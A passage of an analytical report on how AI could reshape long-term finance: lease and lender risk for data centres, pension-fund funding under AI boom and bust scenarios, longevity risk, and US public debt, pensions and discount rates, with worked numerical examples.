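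A gas plant that serves a single campus may have no other buyer for its power. If it would earn the same amount every year for 40 years and investors discount at 8%, a 20-year contract covers 82% of its value and a 12-year contract covers 63%. Most of the plant's value therefore depends on the tenant paying as promised.

### What it costs to share the risk

A tenant can pay for the right to leave early through higher rent or a larger exit fee. In the data centre example, suppose there is a 20% chance that the tenant will leave after five years, and that the next tenant would pay only $15 million a year for the remaining ten. With no exit fee, the right to leave would cost the landlord about $27 million on average in present value. To cover this, the landlord would need an extra $6.6 million a year in rent for the first five years, or an extra $3.7 million a year if the tenant also had to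 pay the $84 million exit fee on leaving.

The lender could instead ask for faster repayment. To reduce the debt to $150 million by year five, the landlord would have to pay $47 million a year, which is more than the rent. A smaller loan would be more realistic, but the landlord would have to put in more money and would want a higher return on it.

Tenants can also pay suppliers to wait for their money. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the notes cover Anthropic's chip rent and that the interest compounds instead of being paid in cash. At 9%, each dollar of rent deferred for five years becomes a debt of $1.54. Anthropic is also trying to reduce the risk to its revenue by offering customers lower prices for multi-year contracts they can't cancel.

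A third party can guarantee the debt or the resale value. Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of the roughly $35 billion borrowed by a company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The guarantee presumably lowers the interest rate, and Broadcom gains because it helps make the chips. But if demand for AI fell, the chips would lose value and Broadcom's sales would probably fall too. Lenders should therefore give its guarantee less weight than one from an equally strong company outside the industry.

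## What should pension funds and insurers prepare for?

Pension funds and insurers own many of the buildings, bonds and shares discussed so far, and they owe money to people who may still be alive in the 2080s. How AI could hurt them depends on what they have promised.

A defined-benefit fund promises its members a set income for life, whatever its investments earn. If the money runs short, someone else, usually the employer, has to make up the difference. An insurer that sells annuities, which pay an income for life in return for a single payment, makes the same kind of promise and backs it with its shareholders' money. A defined-contribution fund invests its members' savings and owes each member only the current value of their account, so the members bear any losses.

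### What a promised pension is worth

An actuary values a promise by multiplying each future payment by the chance that the member will be alive to receive it, then discounting the result. All the worked examples here are illustrative. In the earlier example, the first $20,000 of the 35-year-old worker's pension cost $9,530 at a real yield of 2.5%, assuming the worker would live to collect it. With a 90% chance of reaching 65, it costs about $8,580. The payment due at 95 adds only $455 if the worker has a 10% chance of reaching that age, but it would add about $1,820 if better medicine raised the chance to 40%.

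The discount rate can matter even more. Many American public pension plans discount at the return they expect on their investments, which is usually well above the yield on a government bond. A payment of $100 due in 15 years counts as $69 of debt at a discount rate of 2.5% but only $39 at 6.5%. If optimism about AI shares leads such a plan to raise its expected return, the plan can report a smaller debt even though it owes its members the same amount.

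AI could reach a defined-benefit fund by at least six routes:

| What AI changes | Effect on the fund |
|---|---|
| Asset prices | Shares may soar or crash, and companies that AI displaces may default on their loans |
| Discount rates | Lower yields make every promise more expensive, and higher yields make it cheaper |
| Wages and contributions | Lower pay brings in less money, though it also reduces future pensions that depend on pay |
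| Number of members | If fewer young people join, a smaller payroll has to repair any deficit |
| Inflation | Pensions that rise with prices cost more if inflation picks up |
| Length of life | Better medicine means more years of payments |

A pension fund could face several changes at once. If AI replaced many workers and also improved medicine, share prices might rise, contributions might fall and members might live longer, all within the same decade.

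### The Norwegian stress test

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global invests the country's oil wealth and, despite its name, promises nobody a pension. Norges Bank Investment Management, a part of the central bank, runs it and publishes yearly estimates of what various disasters would do to it. These are the results in the January 2026 edition of Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing*:

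| Scenario | Shares | Bonds | Whole fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI correction | −53% | +10% | −35% |
| Fragmented world (trade war) | −49% | −5% | −37% |
| Regional debt crisis | −39% | −15% | −32% |
| Extreme weather | −24% | −10% | −20% |

The analysts begin each test with a story. In the "AI correction" story, companies have spent heavily on AI but productivity doesn't rise, so investors stop expecting fast growth. The analysts translate this story into changes in dividend growth, expected inflation, real interest rates and the extra returns investors want for holding shares and long bonds, using past crises and other models as a guide. They then estimate how sensitive each kind of asset is to each change and compare the resulting prices with current ones. For example, if expected dividends dropped by 15%, and the gap between the return investors require and dividend growth widened from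 2.5 to 4.5 percentage points, share prices would fall by 53%.

Bonds gain in this scenario because central banks cut interest rates, but the gain offsets only about 7% of the loss on shares. The AI correction is harsher than a repeat of the 2008–09 market movements. When the analysts applied those movements to the fund's holdings at the end of 2025, shares lost 41% and the whole fund lost 30%.

In the AI correction scenario, AI fails to raise productivity. The scenario doesn't cover the possibility that AI raises productivity and displaces workers. This omission matters more for an ordinary pension fund that copies the scenario than for Norway's fund, because Norway's fund doesn't collect contributions from wages.

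In August 2026, DW's *Norway wealth fund sounds alarm on AI stock market bubble* (2026) reported a much smaller loss. It quoted Javier Capape, a specialist in sovereign wealth funds, who said the manager's own test put the loss from an AI correction at around 18%. That figure comes from the previous year's edition of Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing*, in which shares fell by 29% and bonds gained 9%. The manager made the scenario more severe for 2026 because the stock market had become more concentrated and spending on AI had grown. DW also gave the 18% loss as €432 billion, but that is the amount in dollars. For a fund worth €2.07 trillion, an 18% loss is about €373 billion and a 35% loss is about €725 billion.

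Nicolai Tangen, who heads the manager, described a worse scenario that month in *The Finance Speech* (Tangen, 2026), again one in which AI disappoints investors. An AI bubble bursts during a trade war between the United States and China, and shares lose at least 80%, as in the 1930s. The fund would shrink from over 22,000 billion kroner to under 10,000 billion. Norway's rule is to spend no more than 3% of the fund a year, which would then allow about 290 billion kroner, half of what the 2026 budget takes.

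### One pension fund in three futures

Now suppose that shares fall by the same 53% in a fund that does promise pensions. The fund starts with assets of 100, split 60 in shares and 40 in bonds, and promises also worth 100. The bonds and the promises both have a duration of 15, so a one-point fall in yields raises the value of each by about 15%. In the first future, yields fall by 0.7 points, so the bonds gain about 10%, as in the Norwegian test.

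| Future | Shares | Bonds | All assets | Promises | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI disappoints: shares −53%, yields −0.7 points | 28.2 | 44.2 | 72.4 | 110.5 | 66% |
| AI succeeds: shares +20%, yields +2 points | 72 | 28 | 100 | 70 | 143% |
| AI succeeds: shares +20%, yields −1 point | 72 | 46 | 118 | 115 | 103% |

In the second future, the fund's assets don't grow, but it has far more than it needs because higher yields have reduced the present value of the pensions it has promised. In the third, the same boom in shares hardly improves the fund's position. Trustees who correctly predicted AI's success would still need to know whether yields would rise or fall, which depends partly on whether people borrow because they expect to be richer or save because they fear being poorer.

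These figures are first-order approximations. Allowing for the curved relationship between bond prices and yields lowers the 143% to about 137% and changes the other two by less than a percentage point. The example also assumes that all yields move by the same amount at once.

Many real funds start out better funded. EIOPA (2025), the European regulator for insurers and workplace pension funds, put the pension funds' combined assets at over 120% of the pensions they have promised. A fund that started at 120% with the same mix of investments would still fall to 79% if AI fell short of expectations.

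A saver with no guaranteed retirement income is in much the same position. If someone about to retire has $100,000 in the same mix, it falls to $72,400 in the first future. Annuities also cost about 10.5% more because yields have fallen, so the remaining money buys only 66% of the income that the original $100,000 would have bought before. In the second future, the saver still has $100,000, and it buys 43% more income.

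### What matching protects

The usual defence against changes in yields is liability matching, which means holding bonds that rise and fall in value with the promises. The fund in the example has bonds of the right duration but not enough of them. If yields fall by one percentage point, its promises grow by 15 and its bonds by only 6.

The fund could sell its shares and buy more bonds. Or it could keep the shares and add interest-rate swaps, contracts that pay out when yields fall and cost money when they rise. These would be the funding levels, with swaps that cover the whole gap:

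| Future | 60 shares, 40 bonds | The same, with swaps | 100 in matching bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI disappoints | 66% | 71% | 100% |
| AI succeeds, yields rise | 143% | 117% | 100% |
| AI succeeds, yields fall | 103% | 110% | 100% |

Swaps remove most of the difference between the two successful futures, but they offer little protection in the crash, because the losses there come from shares. Matching bonds remove both risks, but they earn less than shares are expected to, so the employer has to contribute more from the start.

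Even a fund that holds only matching bonds is exposed to inflation and to pensioners living longer than expected. If its pensions rise with prices but its bonds pay fixed amounts, a one-percentage-point rise in expected inflation that raises yields by the same amount would leave it 85% funded. Inflation-linked bonds solve that problem, but no ordinary bond pays more when pensioners live longer.

Swaps can also leave a healthy fund short of cash. If yields rise by two points, the fund in the example becomes better funded but has to hand over 18 to its swap counterparties, perhaps within days. It could cover this with its bonds, which are now worth 28. If yields rose by three points, it would owe 27 and its bonds would be worth only 22, so it would have to sell shares as well.

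EIOPA's *Europe-wide liquidity stress test of occupational pension funds confirms vulnerability* (2025) found this weakness in real funds, though it judged their buffers adequate overall. AEIP's *Pension funds show resilience in 2025 EIOPA liquidity stress test* (2026), a statement from an association of pension institutions, reports that in the scenario where yields rose, the funds went from €74 billion of spare liquidity to a €60 billion shortage. Their countermeasures turned that shortage into a €15 billion surplus. In the scenario where yields fell, they still had €56 billion to spare before taking any action. An AI boom that raised yields quickly could therefore improve funds' solvency and force them to raise cash urgently in the same week.

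### Limits on assets that are hard to sell

The danger of such a scramble is the best argument for limiting private loans, buildings and stakes in unlisted companies. A fund can breach such a limit without buying anything. Suppose it holds 40% of its assets in listed shares and 20% in unlisted ones. If listed shares fall by 53% before the unlisted ones are revalued, the unlisted holdings grow to 24% of the fund.

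A strict limit also has a cost. Pension funds rarely need all their money at once, so they are natural buyers of assets that pay more because they are hard to sell, and much of the equity in AI companies is still private. Loans to software firms, a type of private asset that has caused alarm, are unlikely to ruin many European funds on their own. Private credit of all kinds makes up 1.4% of euro area pension funds' assets and 2.3% of insurers', according to European Central Bank figures in Insurance Journal (2026).

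### Is the fund as diversified as it looks?

Diversification helps most when assets respond to different events, but AI now affects most kinds of asset. 赵's *如何回避AI？*, a Chinese-language summary of a Bloomberg report from September 2026, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that chipmakers, big cloud companies and other AI infrastructure firms made up about 40% of the S&P 500's value. It also cites Apollo, an investment firm, which found that AI-related borrowers had issued nearly half of the year's investment-grade bonds. A fund that sells technology shares to buy corporate bonds and infrastructure may end up lending to the same companies and owning their data centres.

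Funds also find it hard to measure how much AI they own. Los Angeles County's pension fund went through its holdings in detail and still arrived at a range of 8% to 19%. Some American public pensions lack good regular reports on their shareholdings, according to Anthony Randazzo of the research group Equable, whom Royal (2026) quotes in *Are public pensions embracing AI too much?*

In October 2026 Britain's Pensions Regulator warned of "hidden exposure" to AI, according to Professional Pensions' *TPR publishes guidance to help guard against 'hidden' AI portfolio exposure* (2026). Actuarial Post's *TPR guidance on “hidden” AI risks in pension portfolios* reports that the regulator expects trustees to add up direct and indirect exposure across the whole portfolio, test it against severe but plausible market conditions, check whether diversification would still work in a downturn, and challenge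 their advisers. These steps are sensible, but they concern the fund's assets, and trustees could take all of them without considering how AI might affect members' jobs or lifespans.

### Why longer lives cost more

Suppose a pension pays $20,000 a year from age 65, and the real interest rate is 3%. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume everyone lives for the same number of years afterwards:

| Years of payments | Cost at age 65 | Increase |
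|---|---|---|
| 20 | $297,500 | |
| 21 | $308,300 | 3.6% |
| 25 | $348,300 | 17% |
| 30 | $392,000 | 32% |

Paying benefits for 30 years instead of 20 means 50% more payments but raises the cost by only 32%, because discounting reduces the value of the last payments most. Discounting has less effect when interest rates are low. Extending payments from 20 years to 25 raises the cost by 13% at an interest rate of 5% and by 22% at a rate of 1%.

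Actuaries normally revise life expectancy in small steps. The standard British mortality model for 2025 added one to two months at most ages, as Caine and Harris (2026) report in *Latest mortality model will lead to longer life expectancies for most schemes*. In Canada, new tables added roughly a year of life at 65 and raised pension liabilities by 2% to 3%, according to Benefits Canada's *Rising life expectancy increasing liabilities, service costs for pension plan sponsors* (2026). The Canadian increase came from better methods and was unrelated to AI.

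AI could change the trend in mortality. An essay published by the Society of Actuaries points out that most mortality forecasts extrapolate from the past, so they can't anticipate a technology that does this. WTW (2025), a consultancy, considered an extreme case in which AI's medical benefits changed a typical pension scheme's liabilities by 25%. It thought a smaller effect was more likely, because a change that large would require everything to go right quickly, and it warned readers not to put much trust in any of the estimates.

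There is little sign of such a break yet. LCP's *Longevity Report 2026* (2026) finds it unclear whether AI can meaningfully lengthen lives and expects the first effects to come from smoother running of health services. Even so, Swiss Re, a reinsurer, projects that death rates from five major cancers will fall by 19% to 38% in the United States by 2044, according to Actuarial Post's *Future of Cancer*. The projection draws on prevention, earlier detection and better treatment, and AI might speed up all three. Actuarial Post's *Health innovations may trigger longevity challenge* reports that 88% of trustees in a Standard Life survey had not yet had the chance to decide how health innovations might affect their liabilities.

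Longer lives would harm a pension fund most in a future where AI succeeds. In the fund's third future, it is 103% funded. If its members also live five years longer, the cost of its promises rises by 17% to 135, against assets of 118. The fund is then only 88% funded, even though its shares have gained 20%. If the employer's payroll is 25 a year, closing the gap of about 17 over ten years takes nearly 7% of pay, before interest. If AI has also halved the payroll, closing the gap takes over 13% of pay.

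A fund can pass this risk on through a longevity swap, in which it makes a fixed series of payments and receives whatever its pensioners are owed. British schemes and insurers used almost £26 billion of these swaps in 2025, a record, according to Pensions Age's *Pension schemes set to face life expectancy ‘inflexion point’*. Swaps transfer the risk without removing it, so a general advance in medicine would raise costs for every company that had taken it on.

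Insurers that sell life cover as well as annuities are partly protected, because they pay death claims later when people live longer. The protection is only partial because the two products have different customers. A treatment that added years to the lives of 85-year-olds would make annuities much more expensive to provide but barely delay death claims for an insurer whose life policies mostly expire at 65. Insurers also hold spare capital, and EIOPA's December 2025 figures put the median European life insurer at 235% of its requirement. But regulators set that requirement to cover the worst year in 200, and insurers can't use past deaths to estimate how bad such a year might be if AI transformed medicine.

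### Pensions that can go down

A fund can also promise less by offering conditional benefits, which rise or fall with the fund's results, so nobody has to rescue it. The Netherlands is moving its workplace pensions to such a system, with fixed contributions, under a law that took effect in 2023 and sets a deadline of 2028. In the more collective of the two main versions, a reserve of up to 15% of the fund's assets can soften pension cuts in bad years.

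*Putting savers first* (2026), a report by the IFoA, the British actuaries' professional body, argues that collective schemes could give many savers higher expected returns and steadier incomes than individual accounts. For AI risk, the main advantage of these schemes is that the pension doesn't depend on an employer surviving for fifty years. The main drawback is that pensions can be cut, and pensioners can't go back to work to make up the loss. Those who planned around a guaranteed income might have made different choices if they had known it could fall.

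The speed of pension cuts affects how the loss is shared between older and younger members. If the fund that dropped to 66% cut pensions immediately, every member would lose 34%. If it spread the cut evenly over ten years, a pensioner who died after five would have received, on average, about 10% less than their full pension each year. Younger members' pensions would then have to fall below 66% to make up the difference. A full Dutch reserve would cover less than half of a shortfall this large.

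Sharing losses between generations makes sense after an ordinary crash, because young members still have decades of wages ahead of them. It would also work if AI disappoints and most people keep their jobs. If AI succeeds and displaces workers, the young may lose much of their future wages while the fund's shares rise, and fairness would require transfers from pensioners to workers. A fund whose rules only delay cuts for pensioners would add to the unfairness. It would also need new members to share the losses, and AI might reduce how many people join.

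### The case against betting on one timeline

Suppose trustees are sure that transformative AI will arrive within ten years and will push yields up, so they move the whole fund into shares. If they are right, the fund ends up 171% funded. If AI succeeds but yields fall, it reaches 104%, hardly better than the mixed fund. If AI disappoints, it falls to 43%. The losses matter more than the gains, because members who were promised a pension usually receive no more when the fund has a surplus but may receive less if the fund and the employer both run out of money.

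Betting on a crash also requires good timing. The Bloomberg report mentions an index of AI shares that beat the wider market by about 11 percentage points a year for roughly two years. If that continued, a fund that held 10 percentage points less of its money in those shares would lag by about 1.1 points a year. Avoiding a 53% crash would save it 5.3 points, so the bet would lose money if the crash took more than about five years.

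Norway's fund has almost no room for such bets. IPE (2026) reports that its eight largest shareholdings, all in technology companies, made up 20% of the fund at the end of 2025, and that Tangen said the manager couldn't simply sell out of AI companies. Under its mandate, the fund's expected shortfall against its benchmark in very bad years can't exceed 3.75 percentage points. If it sold all eight holdings and they then beat everything else by 20 points in a year, it would fall 4 points behind. Karin Thorburn, a finance professor who served on a government panel about the fund, told DW that anyone betting against the markets could be wrong half the time.

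Following the index is arguably also a bet, now that so much of the index depends on AI. Trustees who expect transformative AI soon can act on that forecast in ways that cost little if it is wrong. They can hold enough cash and bonds to survive a sudden rise in yields, and insure against some of the risk that members live much longer. If pensions are conditional, trustees can agree now on the rules for cutting them, while nobody knows which generation will need the money.

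## How should governments plan debt, public pensions and public works?

A government that sells a thirty-year bond, promises a pension to a 25-year-old or builds a power line is counting on tax revenue from an economy that AI may change. Unlike a pension fund, it can raise taxes if it has promised too much. Faster growth should make its promises easier to keep, but only if the government can tax that growth.

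### How debt grows

Economists usually compare a government's debt with the country's yearly output, or GDP. Let b be debt as a share of GDP, i the average interest rate on it and g the growth rate of GDP, both including inflation. The primary deficit, d, is the amount by which spending other than interest exceeds revenue, also as a share of GDP. A year later, the debt ratio is

b × (1 + i) ÷ (1 + g) + d

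so it changes by roughly (i − g) × b + d.

Suppose debt is 100% of GDP, the interest rate is 3.5%, GDP grows by 4% and the primary deficit is 2.5% (all the worked examples here are illustrative). Debt reaches 102% of GDP after one year. These are the ratios after ten:

| Change to the example | Debt after ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 120% |
| Growth one point higher | 110% |
| Growth and interest both one point higher | 120% |
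| The same, with a primary deficit of 1.5% | 110% |
| Interest one point higher, growth unchanged | 130% |

If interest rates rise as much as growth, existing debt is as much of a burden as before, and any improvement has to come from a smaller primary deficit. The last row could describe a country that adopts AI slowly. Silicon Continent warns that AI could push up interest rates worldwide while growth lags in Europe, which would strain European governments' budgets.

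Higher interest rates take time to affect all of a government's debt. Bales, an economist at the German state bank KfW, assumes in *The silent wager* (2026) that American debt rolls over to current rates in about six years. If a government with debt of 100% of GDP refinanced a sixth of it each year, a two-point rise in rates would add 0.33% of GDP to its annual interest costs in the first year and 2% by the sixth.

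Borrowing for longer would delay that cost, but the US Treasury has shifted toward shorter loans. According to *America's Risky Debt* (Lustig, 2026), it did so because investors no longer pay extra for the safety of long Treasury bonds. Shorter loans leave the Treasury more exposed if AI raises interest rates but save it money if AI lowers them, so a government can't use an AI timeline alone to decide how long to borrow for.

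### The bet inside a government bond

Whether AI would narrow the primary deficit depends on how revenue and spending respond to growth. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that revenue responds far more than spending. In the United States, higher pay pushes people into higher tax brackets. Health spending on older people depends mostly on the number of older people, and pensions already being paid rise only with prices.

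The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for Congress, publishes rules of thumb for how productivity growth affects the budget. If productivity grew by 0.1 percentage points a year less for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion of revenue, but spending on programmes such as pensions and health care would fall by only $43 billion. Faster growth should have the opposite effect. Future surpluses have to cover the debt, so Treasury bondholders are exposed to the risk of slow productivity growth.

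Kung, Lustig and Paron value the government's future surpluses much as an investor would value a company's profits. They start from CBO's thirty-year projection, vary the growth rate, and discount the surpluses at Treasury yields plus 2.6 percentage points to account for the risk that GDP is lower than expected. Raising annual growth by 0.1 percentage points adds $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt, or about 4% of its $32.1 trillion market value. This estimate assumes that real interest rates eventually rise as much as growth does. If rates did not change, the gain would be $2.5 trillion.

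The calculation depends heavily on the distant future. Over the next thirty years, the government is expected to run deficits worth $12.5 trillion today. To match the market price of the debt, the three economists assume that surpluses after 2055 are worth $44.6 trillion today. They can therefore use their model to estimate roughly how much the value of the debt would change with growth, but not to judge whether the bonds are worth their price.

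It is also unclear how far yields would fall. Kung, Lustig and Paron say in one part of their paper that 0.1 percentage points of extra growth would lower yields by about 0.7 points, and in another part that it would lower them by 1.01. A 4% rise in the debt's value fits the smaller figure if the debt has a duration of just under six years, and the larger one if its duration is four. Even the smaller figure looks high, since Bales assumes a fall of 0.3 points for the same extra growth and calls that highly optimistic.

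They also give two figures, 1.07 and 1.53, for the revenue elasticity, which is the percentage by which revenue rises when GDP rises by 1%. Bales also reports the 1.53 figure. CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projects that revenue will rise from $5.9 trillion in 2027 to $8.3 trillion in 2036. If revenue grew at the same rate as GDP, growth that was 0.1 percentage points slower would reduce revenue by about $410 billion over those ten years. The $572 billion loss therefore implies an elasticity of about 1.4.

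CBO's thirty-year figures support the lower number. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) reports that an extra half a percentage point of annual productivity growth makes GDP 16% larger after thirty years but raises revenue as a share of GDP by only 0.14 percentage points. That implies an elasticity of revenue with respect to GDP of about 1.05. On this evidence, most of the long-run fiscal gain comes from spending growing more slowly than the economy, rather than from people moving into higher tax brackets.

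Bondholders may also gain less from faster growth than the model suggests. In the model, an extra percentage point of growth raises the value of the surpluses by 108%, and one point less lowers it by 87%, so Kung, Lustig and Paron conclude that bondholders benefit from uncertainty about growth. But the government never pays more on a Treasury bond than it promised. If surpluses doubled, Congress would probably cut taxes, and bondholders would gain mainly from lower inflation and less fear of default.

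There is some evidence that budget news moves bond prices. Lustig reports that Treasury debt lost a cumulative total of about 21% of its value on days with large deficit news between 1997 and 2022. But Christensen and Rudebusch found that such news explains little of the recent rise in long-run real rates.

### What AI might do to American debt

In February, CBO (2026) projected that federal debt would rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 120% in 2036. Dynan and colleagues note that this projection already includes 0.1 percentage points a year of extra productivity growth from AI. Debt is projected to reach 175% of GDP by 2056.

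CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warns that federal borrowing could be about $2.2 trillion higher over a decade if recent productivity gains prove temporary. That figure must reflect much more than the loss of CBO's assumed AI gains, because by the rules of thumb above, losing 0.1 percentage points of growth would add only $388 billion to deficits.

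Several groups have asked how a larger AI boom would affect government finances. The Budget Lab at Yale modelled one with and without heavy job losses (reported in Axios, *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook*, May 2026). A second Yale analysis looked at a shift of income from workers to owners of capital (reported in Axios, *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*, 2026). *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026), a Brookings paper published in July, added the effects of longer lives and defence spending.

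| Projection | Assumed boost from AI | Result | Without the boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale, May | Productivity grows by 2.5% a year for five years | Debt of 100% of GDP in 2035, or 108–112% with heavy job losses | 118% |
| Yale, July | GDP grows by 3.3% a year and workers' share of income falls | $216 billion more revenue in 2030 | Deficit of $2.2 trillion |
| Brookings | A once-in-a-generation productivity surge | Deficit of about 2% of GDP by 2036, before offsets | About 6% |
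| Dynan and colleagues | 0.5 points a year for thirty years, shared in proportion to income | Debt of 136% of GDP in 2056 | 175% |
| Dynan and colleagues | 1 point a year for thirty years, all to owners of capital | Debt of 126% of GDP in 2056 | 175% |
| Bales | 0.2 or 0.4 points a year for thirty years | Debt of 161% or 139% of GDP in 2056 | 185% |

The estimates differ partly because they use different horizons and boosts of different sizes. Bales also removes CBO's AI assumption from the baseline, which is why baseline debt reaches 185% of GDP. The 18-point fall in the debt ratio in Yale's May result looks generous. Productivity grew by 1.8% a year over the last decade, so growth of 2.5% for five years would make GDP only about 3.5% larger than if the 1.8% rate continued. A fall of 18 points probably requires a slower baseline or further gains after the five years.

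Debt projections also depend on interest rates. Bales holds them at 4.3%, while Dynan and colleagues let them rise with growth. If rates didn't rise, debt in their shared-growth scenario would be another 12 points lower.

The largest disagreement is about who earns the extra income. Most federal taxes fall on wages. According to CBO, personal income and payroll taxes bring in about 82% of federal revenue in 2026, and the corporate tax less than 9%. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the richest fifth of households pay an average federal tax rate of 25.9%, but would pay only about 15% on extra capital income from AI. The rate is lower because of generous rules for new investment, gains that owners never realise, and some evasion.

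In the shared-growth scenario, debt is 39 points below the baseline. If the same gains go only to the richest fifth, as wages and profits, debt falls by 49 points because that group pays higher tax rates. Doubling the growth boost in that case should reduce debt by 94 points, but the reduction is only 49 points if all the gains go to capital. The shift from labour to capital cancels the benefit of an extra half-point of growth for thirty years.

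Yale found a similar effect over a shorter period. According to Business Report's *AI could boost the economy, but can it help fix America's debt?*, AI would raise revenue in 2030 by roughly half as much if more income goes to capital.

Lost jobs also cost the government money directly. In Yale's May model, debt in 2035 is about 108% of GDP instead of 100% if many people leave the labour force and each receive $5,500 a year. If they each receive $42,000, about the average value of retirement benefits, debt is 112% of GDP. The thirty-year scenarios leave out most of this cost, so their debt figures are probably too low for a future with large job losses.

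The Brookings paper finds that five side effects could take back more than half of the fiscal gain. Bove (2026), in *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, gives some of the amounts:

| Side effect | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Longer lives | 3 million more people of retirement age in 2036 |
| Fewer workers | About 6 million fewer people working by 2036 |
| Higher interest rates | About $60 billion more in debt service by 2036 |
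| An AI arms race | Over $350 billion of extra defence spending over ten years |
| Income moving to capital | A lower average tax rate |

The headline $2.2 trillion must be a yearly saving, since it equals about 4.7% of CBO's projected GDP for 2036. Half of that is $1.1 trillion, of which interest and defence together account for perhaps a tenth. Longer lives would add $180 billion if each additional older person cost $60,000 a year. Most of the rest would have to come from lost jobs and lower taxes on capital.

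Even a broad boom might help less than projected. Of the 39-point improvement in the shared-growth scenario, 30 points come from non-interest spending falling relative to GDP. Dynan and colleagues say the improvement may be "partly illusory", because Congress has usually kept many kinds of spending roughly stable as a share of GDP. If teachers, soldiers and nurses can earn more elsewhere, the government has to pay more to keep them. Without the spending and revenue effects, only about 7 of the 39 points would remain.

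### Pensions that depend on wages

Many public pension systems use payroll taxes on today's workers to pay today's pensioners. The tax rate they need is

(average pension ÷ average wage) × (pensioners ÷ workers).

If the average pension is 40% of the average wage and there are three workers for each pensioner, the rate is 13.3%. What AI does to that rate depends on indexation, the rule that says whether pensions rise with wages or with prices:

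| What happens | Tax rate if pensions follow wages | Tax rate if pensions follow prices |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Real wages rise by 50% | 13.3% | 8.9% |
| Output rises by 50% but real wages don't | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Real wages fall by 20% and there are 10% fewer workers | 14.8% | 18.5% |

If output rises and wages don't, the pension system still balances, but neither workers nor pensioners share in the boom. If wages start at 60% of output, pensions cost 8% of output before the boom and 5.3% after it. The country could easily afford better pensions, but the payroll tax doesn't apply to the new income.

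If wages and employment fall, indexing pensions to prices protects pensioners at the expense of workers, while indexing them to wages makes pensioners share the loss. A country could guarantee that pensions keep up with prices up to a modest amount and let anything above that follow wages.

The United States combines the two methods. A new pension reflects wage growth over a person's career, then rises with prices. When productivity speeds up, Social Security spending rises slowly at first. Kung, Lustig and Paron estimate that an extra 1% of GDP raises spending by only 0.25% over ten years, but by about 0.81% after thirty, once newer pensioners have replaced older ones. If AI lowered wages, the same delay would leave the system paying pensions based on the old, higher wages for many years.

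The US Social Security payroll tax also applies only to earnings up to a cap. If AI raised the pay of people already above the cap, total wages could grow without bringing in more of this tax. Dynan and colleagues point out that displaced workers would also build up smaller pensions, because they would have fewer years of earnings.

These risks add to an existing shortfall. AEI reports that the reserves behind Social Security's retirement pensions should run out in 2032. It also reports that Social Security and Medicare will cost more than their payroll taxes and premiums bring in, by 2.7% of GDP in 2026 and by an average of 5.2% of GDP a year between 2047 and 2056.

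### Taxes, shares and growth-linked bonds

A broader tax base would let pensioners benefit from growth even if wages stood still. In the example where output rises by half, a 5.3% tax on all income could pay for the old pensions, and an 8% tax could pay for pensions 50% higher. Removing payroll taxes would cut the cost of employing Americans by about 15%, according to Dynan and colleagues, but might weaken public support for pensions that people feel they have earned.

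Taxing capital more heavily would discourage some investment and could drive some of it abroad. A consumption tax avoids part of this problem by taxing owners when they spend their gains. It can also reach fortunes made before the tax existed. But it would collect little from owners who save most of what they earn, and it would burden poorer households unless the government exempted basic spending or paid them a rebate.

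A government can also own shares. This protects it from one kind of tax avoidance, because companies that shift profits to cut their tax bills usually do so to pay more to their shareholders, who would include the government. Dynan and colleagues add that later governments may find it harder to give up public shares than to cut a tax rate.

The fund would have to be large. If it could safely spend 4% of its value each year, it would need to be worth 50% of GDP to cover a pension shortfall of 2% of GDP. Borrowing to buy the shares would put public money at risk. If a government borrowed to build a fund worth 10% of GDP and shares fell by 53%, as in Norway's stress test, it would lose 5.3% of GDP and still owe the debt. Much of the gain from AI may also go to privately held companies, whose share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, according to figures that Dynan and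 colleagues cite.

Growth-linked bonds work differently. Their payments rise when GDP grows quickly and fall when it grows slowly, so they protect a government that borrows on the strength of an AI boom that never comes. Suppose a government with debt of 100% of GDP could borrow at a rate always equal to GDP growth. With a primary deficit of 2.5%, its debt would reach 125% of GDP after ten years, whatever happened to growth:

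| Yearly growth, including inflation | Ordinary debt at 3.5% | Growth-linked debt |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 142% | 125% |
| 4% | 120% | 125% |
| 6% | 101% | 125% |

Investors may charge too much for this protection. Suppose they expected growth of 4% and wanted a return of 6.1%, which is the 3.5% on ordinary debt plus the 2.6-point premium that Kung, Lustig and Paron use for GDP risk. The bonds would then have to pay 2.1 points more than growth each year, and debt would reach about 150% of GDP in all three cases, higher than with ordinary debt even in the slump. Governments also calculate the GDP figures that determine their own payments. In 2023 an English court ordered Argentina to pay investors about €1.3 billion after a dispute over how it had measured growth.

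These bonds would also be a poor match for a system that relies on payroll taxes. If AI raised profits but not wages, the government would owe bondholders more without collecting much more from workers. Publicly owned shares would help most in that case, provided the fund owned the companies that kept the profits. Broadening the tax base is probably the best starting point, because the government wouldn't have to guess which companies those will be.

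### A school, a road and a power line

Governments also have to decide how much to spend today to benefit people decades from now. They discount those future benefits by a yearly percentage called the social discount rate, which many governments base on the Ramsey rule. With 1% for impatience and an η of 1, as before, the rate is 3% if governments expect consumption per person to grow by 2% a year, and 6% if they expect 5% growth.

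A school might cost $25 million and bring benefits worth $1 million a year for 60 years. Those benefits are worth $27.7 million today at a discount rate of 3%, but only $16.2 million at 6%. A government that expected AI to speed up growth, and so raise the discount rate, might therefore decide not to build the school.

Raising the discount rate to account for AI while leaving a school's benefits unchanged would often be a mistake, because it assumes that people will grow much richer without wanting better schools. Richer parents may value a good school more. If the benefits start at $1 million and grow as fast as incomes, they are worth about $44 million with growth of 2% and $43 million with growth of 5%.

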